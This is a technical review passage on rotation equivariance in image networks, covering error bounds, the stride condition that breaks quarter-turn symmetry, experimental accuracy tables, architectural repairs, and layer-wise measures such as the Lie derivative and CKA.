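With eight orientations, an arbitrary rotation can differ from the nearest built-in one by up to 22.5 degrees. In an image 224 pixels wide, a rotation of that size moves a point at the middle of one side by 44 pixels. With 24 orientations, the difference is at most 7.5 degrees, and the point moves by at most 15 pixels.

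Networks do improve in this way. On photographs turned by random angles, Fu and colleagues measured an average relative error that fell from 0.43 with four orientations to 0.07 with 24. Bai, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Regularization-Guided Equivariant Approach for Image Restoration*, object that in practice the mesh size h cannot be zero and the number of orientations t cannot be infinite. In their example with four orientations, round shapes in the feature maps came out nearly square. They prefer to train an ordinary network with a penalty on each layer's equivariance error, which encourages the symmetry without enforcing it.

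The power of h in the bound also depends on the network. For networks that enlarge an image to any size, Xie and colleagues derive a bound at arbitrary angles with one term proportional to h and another proportional to 1/t, so halving h only halves the term that depends on the grid. They also prove that networks with two or four orientations have exactly zero error at the built-in angles.

### How large the constants are

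A bound that shrinks with h can still be too large to be useful. The product K gains a factor nᵢ₋₁p²Fᵢ with every layer, so it grows exponentially with depth if these factors exceed 1. Fu and colleagues argue that the standard ways of initializing a network's weights keep each factor bounded.

That would be true if the weights shrank in proportion to 1/(nᵢ₋₁p²). But in He initialisation, one of the schemes they cite, the weights have variance 2/(nᵢ₋₁p²), so a typical weight is √(2/(nᵢ₋₁p²)). The factor is then at least about √(2nᵢ₋₁p²). With 256 maps and five-by-five filters, the sizes in their denoising test, this is 113 for one layer and 12,800 for two.

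The h² term also does not vanish as h shrinks if p stays fixed. The theorem requires each filter to be a smooth function that reaches zero at a distance of (p + 1)h/2 from its centre. With a smaller h, the filter has to fall from its peak to zero over a shorter distance, so its second derivative must be larger, at least 8Fᵢ/((p + 1)²h²). The constant C₁ contains this second derivative, so the h² cancels.

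For three layers of five-by-five filters, C₁h² is then at least 4KF₀ for every h, where F₀ is the maximum brightness in the image. But if the network has no bias terms, its features cannot exceed KF₀ in size, so any two of them differ by at most 2KF₀. The theorem's bound is therefore weaker than the one that follows from the size of the features alone.

The bound can shrink if the filters always cover the same part of the scene, so p doubles whenever h halves. Fu and colleagues consider this case. Most classifiers instead use filters of three or five pixels at every resolution. For them, the theorem shows which quantities matter but gives no usable estimate of the error.

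### A bound that includes interpolation

Kundu and Kondor take the opposite approach and make no assumption about smoothness. Their steerable layer reads the surroundings of each pixel at points on circles, using interpolation, and compares the filter with them at all angles. Each circle has nₐ equally spaced points. If software moves and turns the features by a transformation g with rotation part r, the layer's error is at most

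C(Δ(g) + Δ(r) + nₐ^(−α)) S.

Here Δ is the difference between interpolating once and interpolating twice, S is the sum of the sizes of all the input features, and C does not depend on the input. The exponent α describes the smoothness of the interpolation rule, and is 0 for nearest neighbour and 1 for linear interpolation.

For quarter turns about a pixel, both Δ terms vanish. The remaining term comes from replacing a full circle with nₐ points. It adds no error if the quarter turn maps those points onto one another, as it does when nₐ is a multiple of four. Kundu and Kondor prove that the filter itself has exact quarter-turn symmetry in that case.

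For other angles, the interpolation rule determines whether adding points to the circle reduces the term nₐ^(−α). With linear interpolation, α = 1, so going from 16 to 32 points halves the term. With nearest-neighbour interpolation, α = 0 and the term is 1 for any number of points, because the rule jumps from one pixel to the next and adding points does not smooth the jumps.

The Δ terms do not shrink with either nₐ or h. They describe the worst possible image, such as the single bright pixel in the earlier 45-degree example. The bound is also loose for large images, because the sum S covers the entire image while the layer's output at one position depends only on nearby pixels. However, the bound applies to images rotated in software, which the O(h²) results do not cover.

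### Data with inexact symmetry

These limits all apply to a network that treats every built-in orientation alike. Whether that is appropriate depends on the data. A round cup photographed from the side has an oval rim, so pieces of the rim are not all rotated copies of each other. *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors* uses this example to motivate layers that learn a stretch along with the rotation.

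The vector w describes the stretch by one angle and two scale factors. If ŵ is the stretch that best fits the data, then for the built-in rotations combined with ŵ, the error of the whole network is at most C̃‖w − ŵ‖ + Ch². A finer grid brings this bound to zero only if training has found ŵ, which no theorem guarantees.

Tan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Network Equivariance with Data Symmetry*, measure the imperfection itself. They take a numerical measure of local detail, such as total variation, which adds up the changes in brightness across an image, and average it over the whole dataset. The symmetry error ε is the most that this average can change when the images turn. For an ideal restoration method, they prove that the mean squared equivariance error is at most

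Ch² + Ĉε.

Since the left side is a squared error, the typical error has one part proportional to h, which comes from the grid, and another proportional to √ε. Halving h therefore halves the grid part, while halving the other part requires reducing ε to a quarter. The proof assumes that the restoration problem has a stable best solution, meaning that any departure from it raises the objective function at least in proportion to the squared distance.

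Tan and colleagues derive a trade-off from this. Forcing a network to be equivariant can raise its training error by an amount that goes to zero as h and ε do. But sharing filters across T orientations divides part of the upper bound on the gap between training and test error by √T, which is 2 for quarter turns (T = 4). Equivariance is therefore most attractive when the data are nearly symmetric and there are few training images. They offer this as a heuristic because the constants are hard to compute.

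A small ε is not enough to show that a classifier handles rotation well, because ε does not depend on the labels. For example, ε could be small for handwritten digits because their average amount of local detail is nearly the same at every angle, even though a rotated 6 can be confused with a 9.

### From features to labels

The bounds of Fu, Xie, Tan and their colleagues all come from work on image restoration, which needs equivariance, whereas classification needs invariance. Their theory of convolutional layers also applies to classifiers, which use the same layers, but a classifier takes two further steps to turn the layers' features into a label.

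The classifier must first pool its features over positions and orientations. Suppose each feature of the rotated image is within E of the corresponding feature in the rotated feature map of the original. After a quarter turn, the pooled averages differ by at most E. After an off-grid rotation, the pooled error can exceed E even if the layers are exactly equivariant, because rotating the feature map can change its average as corners leave the frame and new ones enter. A cyclic shift along the orientation axis also exists only for the built-in angles, so for other angles, such as 20 degrees, the bound has to apply after pooling over orientation.

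The other step computes the scores, typically each as a weighted sum of the pooled features. If each feature changes by at most E, the gap between the two highest scores changes by at most E times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. With 64 features, weights that differ by 0.5 on average, and E = 0.02, the gap can change by up to 0.64. An image with a gap of 1 therefore keeps its top label ahead of the second, but one with a gap of 0.5 may not.

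The same feature error can change the label of one image but not another. The bounds limit E, at least in principle, but the gap between the two class scores depends on the image and on training. Even a large feature error may not change the label, since it may affect features that both scores weight equally.

Experiments confirm that equivariance is separate from success at a task. Shen and colleagues trained small networks of similar size on 12,000 handwritten digits rotated by random angles. An ordinary network misclassified 5.03 per cent of new rotated digits, Cohen and Welling's design with four orientations misclassified 2.28 per cent, and the derivative-based design with eight orientations misclassified 1.87 per cent. The last two designs differ in both their filters and their number of orientations, so either difference could explain the eight-orientation design's lower error rate.

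When Fu and colleagues put the same derivative-based layers into a network for removing noise, it did worse than an ordinary one, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 29.55 decibels against 30.57 on a set of city photographs. They attribute this to the limited range of filters the layers can represent. A design with eight orientations and more flexible filters, built from Fourier series, reached 31.05 decibels.

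## Proof and experiment on downsampling: how even quarter turns fail

Group convolutions are exactly equivariant to quarter turns only if each layer samples the same parts of the picture before and after the turn, which pooling and strided layers often fail to do. In *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) proved that one extra row and column of pixels can determine whether a network keeps this symmetry, and measured what happens to networks that lose it.

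### Where the windows fall

A strided layer places its first window in the top-left corner and stops when the next window no longer fits. Any leftover columns are at the right, and any leftover rows are at the bottom. After a quarter turn, the layer again starts at the top left, but a different corner of the picture is now there.

Edixhoven and colleagues illustrate this with a five-by-five image whose pixels have the values 0 to 24, row by row. A max-pooling layer with two-by-two windows and stride 2 keeps the largest value in each window. On the upright image it gives 6 and 8 in the top row and 16 and 18 in the bottom row. If the layer were equivariant, pooling and turning could change places:

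| Order | Top row of result | Bottom row of result |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, then turn clockwise | 16, 6 | 18, 8 |
| Turn clockwise, then pool | 21, 11 | 23, 13 |

The two results have no value in common. On the upright image, the layer skips the right column and the bottom row. On the turned image, it skips the original right column and top row, so all its windows sit one pixel lower on the original image.

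### The stride condition

Let the input be i × i pixels, the window k × k pixels and the stride s. If positions are counted from 0, the output at position x along a row is computed from input columns sx to sx + k − 1.

A quarter turn reverses one of the two axes, so pixel j along that axis moves to i − 1 − j. The pixels of the window that started at sx now start at i − k − sx. The layer has a window there only if that number is a multiple of s. Since sx is already a multiple of s, i − k must be one too:

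(i − k) mod s = 0,

where "mod s" means the remainder after division by s. The other axis keeps its order and adds no condition. A half turn reverses both axes and leads to the same equation.

If the remainder r is not 0, the layer leaves r columns unread, and a quarter turn shifts its windows by r pixels. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) explains that a convolution with stride s keeps only every s-th value, so it is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of s. Since r is smaller than s, any nonzero remainder breaks the symmetry.

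In the five-by-five example, (5 − 2) mod 2 = 1, so the condition fails. It would hold if the image were four or six pixels wide, or if the window were three-by-three. With stride 2, the condition holds when the image and window widths are both even or both odd, so a three-by-three window works on an image 33 pixels wide but not on one 32 pixels wide. When windows sit side by side without overlapping, as with the patches of a vision transformer, k equals s and the image width must be a multiple of s.

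Adding p pixels of padding on every side replaces i by i + 2p in the condition. For stride 2 this never changes the result, because 2p is even. One pixel of padding turns 32 and 33 into 34 and 35, and 34 − 3 is still odd while 35 − 3 is still even. For stride 3 padding can change the result. An eight-pixel image with three-pixel windows fails without padding, since 8 − 3 = 5 is not a multiple of 3, but passes with two pixels on each side, since 12 − 3 = 9 is. The padding must also be symmetric. If software always adds an extra column on the right, that column is still on the right after the image is turned, and the windows still fall in different places.

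A deep network has to meet the condition at every layer. The standard ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, halves the image five times, each time with a window of odd size. The usual 224-pixel input shrinks to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7 and fails the condition at all five steps, while a 225-pixel input shrinks to 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8 and meets it each time.

### Telling a picture from its rotation

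Edixhoven and colleagues tested whether a network could exploit the flaw. They built a network whose output should not change under quarter turns. It had a single group-convolution layer with three-by-three filters, stride 2 and one pixel of padding, followed by an average over all positions, a maximum over the four orientations and a final layer with two outputs. They trained it to distinguish one 32-by-32 image from the same image turned by 90 degrees, and it did so perfectly. The same design could not learn the task with a 33-by-33 image.

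A simple pattern shows how this is possible. A 32-by-32 image is black except for white pixels (value 1) wherever the row and column numbers are both even. A filter copies the pixel at the centre of each window, and the windows are centred on even rows and columns, so every output is 1. A quarter turn reverses one axis, which moves pixel 0 to 31 and pixel 2 to 29. The white pixels now have odd positions along that axis, so every window is centred on a black pixel and the average output drops from 1 to 0. In a 33-by-33 image, the same turn moves pixel 0 to 32 and pixel 2 to 30, so the white pixels stay on even positions and the average stays at 1.

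Ordinary training does not reward a network for detecting turns. To see whether the symmetry would break anyway, Edixhoven and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with group convolutions on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at the usual 224 pixels. During training, they measured the equivariance error, which is the difference between the features of turned images and the turned features of the originals. The error fell at first. After 30 of the 90 passes through the data, they reduced the size of the training steps. The error then fell further in most of the network but rose steeply in the last stage, where it ended higher than before training.

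Edixhoven and colleagues repeated this on PatchCamelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue used for detecting cancer. The orientation of such tissue is arbitrary, so breaking the symmetry should not help. The early layers had stride 1 and their error stayed at exactly zero, as the theory requires, but the error in the last stage again rose. In an earlier master's thesis with the same title, Edixhoven (2023) observed that this rise did not seem to improve test accuracy. Edixhoven and colleagues leave open whether the network was picking up an unknown bias in the images.

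The rising error is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is not measured relative to the size of the features. If all features doubled during training, the error would double too. The thesis acknowledges this sensitivity but argues that both sets of features should have the same scale because the same filters produce them. That makes each comparison fair, but the features could still grow from one pass to the next. Measuring accuracy on turned images avoids this problem.

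### Accuracy on turned images

For five test sets, Edixhoven and colleagues trained an approximately equivariant network, which violates the stride condition, and an exactly equivariant one, which differs only in having an input size that satisfies it. They also trained a standard network without group convolutions. They tested all three on the ordinary test images and then on the same images in all four orientations, averaging the results. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

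| Test set | Exact, either test | Approximate, ordinary test | Approximate, four orientations | Standard, ordinary test | Standard, four orientations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.41 | 94.80 | 79.19 | 93.20 | 52.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.28 | 75.00 | 58.82 | 70.09 | 38.62 |
| ImageNet | 72.55 | 72.48 | 60.01 | 70.00 | 48.10 |
| Flowers102 | 86.65 | 86.28 | 83.32 | 82.18 | 68.78 |
| PatchCamelyon | 87.40 | 87.52 | 86.66 | 85.35 | 82.43 |

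CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of objects in 10 and 100 classes, and Flowers102 contains photographs of flowers. One column is enough for the exact networks because a quarter turn cannot change their predictions.

Quarter turns involve no interpolation, so the whole drop in accuracy from 94.80 to 79.19 per cent on CIFAR-10 comes from the network. The lower figure understates the drop on rotated images because it is an average over four orientations, one of which is upright. The approximate network must have scored about 74 per cent on the other three. The corresponding figure on ImageNet is about 56 per cent.

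The loss is small when the training images already come in many orientations. Rotating the PatchCamelyon images lowers the approximate network's score by less than one point, so any asymmetry it learned there had little effect on its predictions.

Experiments with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide, confirm that training data can replace the guarantee. The network has only one strided layer, a two-by-two pooling, so it is exact at the even width of 28 and approximate at 27 and 29. Trained on digits at all angles, the three versions scored 96.92, 96.89 and 96.87 per cent on new rotated digits, averaged over 100 training runs each. Trained on upright digits, the exact network did much better on rotated ones than the approximate networks, whose scores varied far more from run to run.

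The exact network's advantage also held at angles between the quarter turns. Edixhoven and colleagues blackened everything outside a central circle in both the training and test images, so that the corners would not reveal the rotation. They trained the networks on digits whose angles clustered around 45 degrees. The exact network became almost invariant to all rotations, while the others did markedly worse at angles that were rare in training. The test images had gone through bilinear interpolation for the exact and approximate networks alike.

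### Defect or useful freedom

The broken symmetry is a defect for anyone who chose group convolutions because they guarantee invariance. Ordinary tests don't reveal it, because the approximate networks perform as well as the exact ones, or better, when the images aren't rotated. A pathologist's software could then give different answers for the same slide depending on how it lay under the microscope. Results on PatchCamelyon suggest that this would happen rarely, but an exact design is meant to prevent it entirely.

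Relaxing exact symmetry can help when images have a natural upright orientation. The approximate network beats the exact one by 1.4 points on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and by 2.7 on CIFAR-100. The size of the gain is uncertain, since the CIFAR-10 difference was only 0.4 points in the earlier thesis. There is no gain on ImageNet. Edixhoven and colleagues suggest that the networks benefit from relaxing a symmetry that the data do not fully have, which fits the trade-off that Tan and colleagues derived for image restoration.

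The digits 6 and 9 show how a network can use orientation. On upright MNIST digits, the approximate networks scored 98.4 to 98.5 per cent and the exact one 97.7. When Edixhoven turned the 6s and 9s upside down, the approximate network's accuracy on both fell to zero by the original labels, though an upside-down 6 does look like a 9. The exact network scored 99 per cent on 6s and 95 per cent on 9s in either orientation. It could do so because handwritten 9s differ from rotated 6s. Many have a straight tail, for example.

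Which network is better depends on how often pictures are turned. On CIFAR-10, the exact network has higher overall accuracy when more than about 7 per cent of pictures are turned, assuming the three turns are equally common. On CIFAR-100, the threshold is about 13 per cent. The share of turned pictures is probably lower than that in most collections of everyday photographs, but it is higher in most collections of satellite images.

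Other researchers relax the symmetry on purpose. *R2Det* (2024), which presents an object detector, objects that equivariant networks assume completely symmetric data. It cites a weaker definition, under which turning the picture x by g may turn the output by any rotation h for which hx = gx. The two definitions differ when the picture itself is symmetric. If a ship looks the same after a half turn, a strictly equivariant network must give an output that also looks the same after a half turn, so it cannot mark one end as the bow. The weaker definition allows it to mark either end.

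The stretch-learning layers of *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors* are another example. In both cases the designer decides where the symmetry may break. In an approximately equivariant network, this depends instead on whether the image has an even or odd number of pixels, which few designers choose with symmetry in mind.

### Repairing the quarter turns

The easiest fix is to change the input size, but if that is inconvenient, a designer can change the layer instead. *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) describes the same failure in group-convolution networks for CIFAR-10 and replaces each strided convolution with a stride-1 convolution followed by max pooling. Two-by-two pooling suits the even image sizes that software usually produces.

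Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection* that such pooling loses too much information about small objects. They insert a "tuning layer" with four-by-four filters, stride 1 and one pixel of padding, which shrinks a map 32 pixels wide to 31. A three-by-three layer with stride 2 and the same padding then meets the condition and produces a map 16 pixels wide, the same size as without the tuning layer.

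This let them compare strict and approximate versions of the same detector on aerial photographs. On the dataset DOTA-v1.0, the strict version scored 79.12 out of 100 in mean average precision, a measure of detection quality, and the approximate one scored 78.45. On DOTA-v1.5, the scores were 73.14 and 72.38. These gains are small, and the tuning layers raised the number of weights from 15.3 to 18.1 million. But the extra weights probably don't explain the gains, because adding tuning layers to an ordinary detector slightly lowered its score.

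Wu and colleagues also found that the approximate version's equivariance error fell during training, the opposite of what Edixhoven and colleagues saw in classifiers. The difference may arise because a detector has to report the angle of each ship or vehicle and so needs features that turn with the image, whereas a classifier does not need them.

Another solution is to rotate the padding along with the filters, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) do in *PreCM*. If the unrotated filter needs an extra column of padding on the right, the copy turned 90 degrees anticlockwise gets an extra row at the top. For any quarter turn of the image, one of the four copies then has its padding in the matching place. This works for any image size, filter size and stride.

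Xu, Liu and colleagues tested the design on segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. Rotating satellite images of lakes and rivers by 90 degrees changed 3.9 per cent of the pixel labels from an ordinary U-Net, a common segmentation network, and 0.00 per cent of those from a U-Net with the new layers. At random angles, the new layers reduced the share from 4.2 to 1.6 per cent. But the ordinary U-Net had no group convolutions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the padding.

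None of these repairs makes a strided layer equivariant to shifts by a single pixel. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates this with a row of values 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Taking the larger of each neighbouring pair and keeping every second result gives 1, 3, 5. If the row is first shifted by one pixel, the same steps give 2, 4, 6. Any rule that keeps the same positions whatever the image contains has this problem. Xu, Kim and colleagues (2021) had already built subsampling layers that are exactly equivariant to both shifts and rotations, in *Group Equivariant Subsampling*. They tested them on autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them. Edixhoven and colleagues point out that these layers need extra computation and that their effect on classification was unknown.

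### Blurring before discarding

Alias-free downsampling instead blurs the feature map before discarding values, so it matters less which ones the layer keeps. In the earlier pattern of white dots, averaging over two-by-two blocks gives 0.25 everywhere away from the border, and the turned and unturned images become indistinguishable. Real filters blur less completely, so they reduce the error but may not eliminate it. Blurring also helps at angles where the stride condition does not apply. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* found that plain subsampling raised the error of an off-grid rotation by 62 per cent, and that blurring first removed most of the increase.

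Rahman and Yeh (2025) extend the idea to the orientation axis in *Group Downsampling with Equivariant Anti-aliasing*. In a network with 24 orientations, keeping only some of them after the early layers saves weights. They derive a version of the sampling theorem for this axis, which gives the condition under which the remaining orientations determine the discarded ones. They also derive a filter that enforces this condition.

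Rahman and Yeh's full network correctly classified 37.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images turned in steps of 10 degrees. Keeping 12 orientations gave 41.0 per cent without the filter and 42.8 with it. Keeping six gave only 28.7 and 30.9 per cent, even though accuracy on upright images was slightly higher than for the full network. Six orientations, spaced 60 degrees apart, leave out turns of 90 and 270 degrees, which is a likely reason for the drop. Keeping eight, which include those turns, gave 37.7 per cent without the filter. The networks were small, and Rahman and Yeh present the experiments mainly as an illustration of the theory.

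Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked rotational symmetry layer by layer in *S3E-Det*, their detector for aerial images with many colour bands. They padded its 1200-by-900 images to 1216 by 928 so that both sides would be multiples of 32, the network's total stride. On the one image they audited, each layer that reduces resolution in the main part of the network added a relative error of only a few millionths at quarter turns. The error in the network's raw predictions was about 0.001 at quarter turns and averaged 0.35 at the angles in between, which they tested in steps of 30 degrees. Rotating the image there and back without running the network gave an error of only 0.014.

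## Measurements inside trained networks: equivariance error and its floor

A layer's equivariance error measures how far e(gx), the features of the rotated image, are from g′e(x), the features of the original image after the matching transformation g′. The design of a group convolution determines g′. An ordinary network's design does not specify how its features should transform, so researchers have to assume g′, fit it to data or use a measure that does not need it.

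Testing with quarter turns leaves the input undamaged but misses any error that arises only between grid positions. Testing with other angles reveals such errors, but the measured error then also includes damage from resampling the input.

### The rate of change at zero degrees

Gruver and colleagues measure how fast a network's output changes as the image starts to turn. If g_t is a rotation by the angle t and g′_t is the matching transformation of the output, the Lie derivative of the network f at the picture x is

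Lf(x) = d/dt [ (g′_t)⁻¹ f(g_t x) ] at t = 0.

The software turns the image slightly, runs the network and turns the output back. If the network is equivariant, the expression in brackets is the same for every t and the derivative is zero. A classifier's probabilities should stay the same when the image turns, so the software doesn't turn them back, and the derivative is their rate of change. If a one-degree turn lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.70 to 0.69 and raises that of "dog" from 0.30 to 0.31, the rates are about −0.01 and 0.01 per degree. The local equivariance error (LEE) is the average of the squared rates over all classes and test images, which is 0.0001 in this example.

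This is a local measure. A network's probabilities can change slowly near upright and still collapse at 40 degrees.

Resampling damages the image even when the rotation is tiny. Gruver and colleagues rotate images with bilinear interpolation. Stripes that repeat every four pixels lose about 1 per cent of their contrast if the source points move by 0.01 of a pixel, and 0.1 per cent if they move by 0.001 of a pixel. Because the loss shrinks only in proportion to the movement, dividing by the angle does not remove it from the derivative.

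The advantage of a derivative is that it obeys the chain rule, which divides the error among the layers. For a layer h followed by a layer f,

L(f ∘ h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J · (Lh)(x),

where J is the Jacobian of f, a table of how strongly each output of f responds to each input. The first term is the error that f adds, and the second is the error of h after it has passed through f. If h has an error of 0.02 per degree and f triples it, h contributes 0.06. If f adds −0.05 of its own, the total is only 0.01. Gruver and colleagues compare the sizes of the contributions, which can therefore add up to more than the network's actual error.

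### Which layers cause the error

In convolutional networks, Gruver and colleagues traced much of the error to downsampling and pointwise nonlinearities. In vision transformers, the first layer, a strided convolution that cuts the image into patches, contributed more than any other layer. The later nonlinear layers contributed about equally to the rest.

All these layers can cause aliasing. For horizontal shifts, Gruver and colleagues prove that aliasing a pattern of n cycles and strength H adds a squared error of

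(2π)² H² (Alias(n) − n)²,

where Alias(n) is the number of cycles that appear on the grid. A pattern coarse enough for the grid adds nothing, because Alias(n) = n. Nine cycles on ten samples appear as −1, so the difference is −10 and the error is about 3,950H².

The theorem covers shifts but not rotations, for which the evidence is indirect. In a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, each kind of layer's share of the error was almost the same whether the image was shifted, rotated or enlarged. This suggests a common cause, plausibly aliasing. However, the Jacobians of the later layers are also the same in all three cases, which may explain part of the similarity.

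Tests that use only whole-pixel shifts or quarter turns cannot detect this error in a pointwise nonlinearity, because the nonlinearity commutes with both. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel reveal the error, but comparing layers of different sizes then requires a normalisation. Gruver and colleagues found that the choice of normalisation could radically change each layer's apparent share of the error. The Lie derivative avoids this problem by measuring every layer's contribution at the network's output.

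Among 410 classifiers available in 2022, more accurate models had lower equivariance errors for shifts, rotations and shears. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks and transformers did not differ significantly, although only convolutional networks have shift equivariance built in. Blurring before downsampling reduced a ResNet-50's shift error, but better training, more data and larger models had a greater effect. Far newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these rankings are out of date.

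The link between LEE and accuracy may also partly reflect confidence. With two classes, the probability p changes at p(1 − p) times the rate of the gap between the class scores. This factor is 0.21 at p = 0.7 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. A more confident network therefore gets a lower LEE even if its scores change just as fast.

### Features that change channels

Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters object in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* that this method assumes that features rotate in a particular way. It rotates each feature map (channel) in space and keeps the maps in the same order, but in steerable networks a rotation also mixes the channels.

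For example, the four rotated copies of the edge filter described earlier gave 3, 0, −3 and 0 on one patch, and 0, 3, 0 and −3 after a quarter turn. If g′ only rotates the maps in space, the predicted values after the turn are still 3, 0, −3 and 0. The difference between the predicted and actual values has length 6, and the features have length 4.24. The relative error is therefore 1.41, even though the layer is exactly equivariant. Including the shift along the orientation axis in g′ reduces the error to zero.

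The objection applies to the breakdown by layer but not to the comparison of 410 classifiers. In the chain rule, any g′ assumed for the features between two layers is applied after the first layer and undone before the second. A wrong choice of g′ moves error from one layer to another without changing the total, which depends only on how the input and final output transform.

Schlesinger and colleagues demonstrated the problem on point clouds, which are lists of coordinates and so can be rotated without interpolation. They used a version of LEE that divides the derivative by the size of the features. An exactly equivariant network got the worst score, 1.00, and an untrained network got the best, 0.25, because its features hardly depended on the input.

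*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) reports a result on molecules that is open to a similar doubt. In one network, it compared the rotated internal features of a molecule with the features of the rotated molecule. Their median cosine similarity was 0.6, about the same as for two different molecules. The study concludes that these features are not equivariant, but they might transform under rotation in a different way from the one the test assumed.

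Ordinary image classifiers also store rotated features in different channels. In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) compare each channel's feature map for the rotated image with every channel's map for the original, rotated to match, and keep the highest correlation. In the early and middle layers of a small digit classifier, this correlation was much higher than the correlation within the same channel. The highest of many correlations is partly high by chance, and this raises scores more in layers with more channels. The method works only for quarter turns, because other rotations would require interpolating the feature maps.

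Fitting a linear g′ to the data can leave a large error even when the features have lost no information. Schlesinger and colleagues took exactly equivariant features and added squares of their weighted sums. The resulting features still contained all the original information, but no linear g′ can describe how such squares change, and the best linear fit left an error of about 0.7.

### Measures that do not need g′

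If a layer is exactly equivariant, its features for the original image determine those for the rotated one, and the reverse. Normalised mutual information (NMI) tests for this. The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to specify an output Y, and the mutual information I(Y; Y′) is the number of bits that Y and Y′ share. Then

NMI = 2I(Y; Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′)),

which is 1 if each output determines the other and 0 if they are independent. Schlesinger and colleagues applied two filters to all 65,536 black-and-white images of four by four pixels and simplified the outputs to keep the number of possible values small. A filter that compares each pixel with its neighbours on all sides scored 1 at every quarter turn. A filter for the horizontal slope scored 0.195 at 90 degrees but 1 at 180 degrees, where its output only changes sign.

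Normalized mutual information (NMI) has two weaknesses. It is useless when nearly every output is unique, because any pairing of unique outputs is one-to-one. With the unfiltered images, even randomly shuffled pairs had the full 16 bits of mutual information. NMI also gives a score of 1 at a quarter turn to any layer that loses no information, even if the layer scrambles the picture.

For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues therefore use centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced to compare networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. CKA compares the similarities between examples instead of the features themselves. For a set of test images, the software subtracts each feature's average over the set. It then fills a table K, where K(i, j) is the inner product of the features of images i and j: the products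 of matching features, added up. A second table K′ does the same for the rotated images. Then

CKA = Σ K(i, j) K′(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² · Σ K′(i, j)²),

with each sum running over all pairs of images. This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

An orthogonal transformation, such as a rearrangement or a change of sign, preserves all inner products, so if g′ is orthogonal and the layer is exactly equivariant, the tables are identical and CKA is 1. A lower value rules out exact equivariance with an orthogonal g′. A value of 1 does not prove that the features follow any particular rule, and raw pixels also score 1 at quarter turns.

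The error measured with CKA (1 − CKA) was correctly zero for the equivariant point-cloud network and 0.46 for the untrained one. On images, Schlesinger and colleagues tested steerable networks at half-degree steps around the full circle. The error fell to zero or nearly zero at each network's built-in angles, but LEE did not reveal any network's symmetry.

### The resampling floor

Between the quarter turns, part of the measured error comes from the rotated input. Schlesinger and colleagues isolated this part by computing 1 − CKA on raw pixels, with no network involved. They used 128 MNIST digits on a grid of 29 by 29 pixels and compared the result with the features of a steerable convolution with 16 orientations:

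| Rotation, plus any quarter turn | Raw pixels | Convolution |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 22.5° | 0.00011 | 0.00032 |
| 45° | 0.00013 | 0.00054 |
| 67.5° | 0.00011 | 0.00026 |

At angles other than quarter turns, the average equivariance error is 0.00012 for the pixels, which is the resampling floor, and 0.00037 for the convolution. All the angles are among the layer's 16 built-in orientations, so its error would be zero on continuous images. The floor was zero to five decimal places on a grid of 57 by 57 pixels, and so was the layer's error on a grid of 113 by 113. Schlesinger and colleagues conclude that the whole error at these angles is a sampling artefact.

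The convolution's error is about three times the floor, but this ratio exaggerates the difference. *AttnDiff* (2026) gives the distance between two tables, each scaled to length 1, as √(2(1 − CKA)). This distance is 0.015 for the pixels and 0.027 for the convolution, a ratio of about 1.8.

The floor could also be much higher for photographs. MNIST digits have black borders, so blacking out the corners removes almost nothing from them. The originals are only 28 pixels wide, so the versions on finer grids must be enlargements with no finer detail. A sharp photograph 113 pixels wide can have detail as fine as the grid allows, and interpolation would still damage that detail.

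Errors far above the floor are too large to come from the input alone. Between the built-in angles, 1 − CKA peaked at 0.04 for the network with 16 orientations and at 0.51 for one with a single orientation. These peaks are more than 300 and 4,000 times the floor, respectively, so they reflect the networks' lack of symmetry at those angles.

### Damage that CKA barely detects

A low floor in CKA does not mean that resampling does little damage. In a second experiment, Schlesinger and colleagues rotated 256 digits by 114.6 degrees (2 radians) and measured the error in two ways. Since they used a steerable network, they knew g′ and could compute the relative error ‖f(gx) − g′f(x)‖ / ‖g′f(x)‖ directly. They repeated this after subsampling the feature map, with and without blurring it first:

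| Feature map | Relative error | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 0.134 | 0.9994 |
| Subsampled | 0.217 | 0.9995 |
| Blurred, then subsampled | 0.153 | 0.9989 |

Subsampling raised the error by 62 per cent, but CKA stayed near 0.999 and was slightly higher for the subsampled map than for the blurred one. These high values depended on comparing features from the same image, because CKA was only about 0.07 when Schlesinger and colleagues paired each image's features with those of a different rotated image.

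An invented example with two features shows how the measures can disagree. Four images have the centred features (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Suppose rotation sets the second feature to zero, so the last two images both become (0, 0) and are no longer distinguishable. The relative error is 0.32, but CKA is still 0.994. Inner products square the sizes of the features, so the large first feature dominates both tables of inner products.

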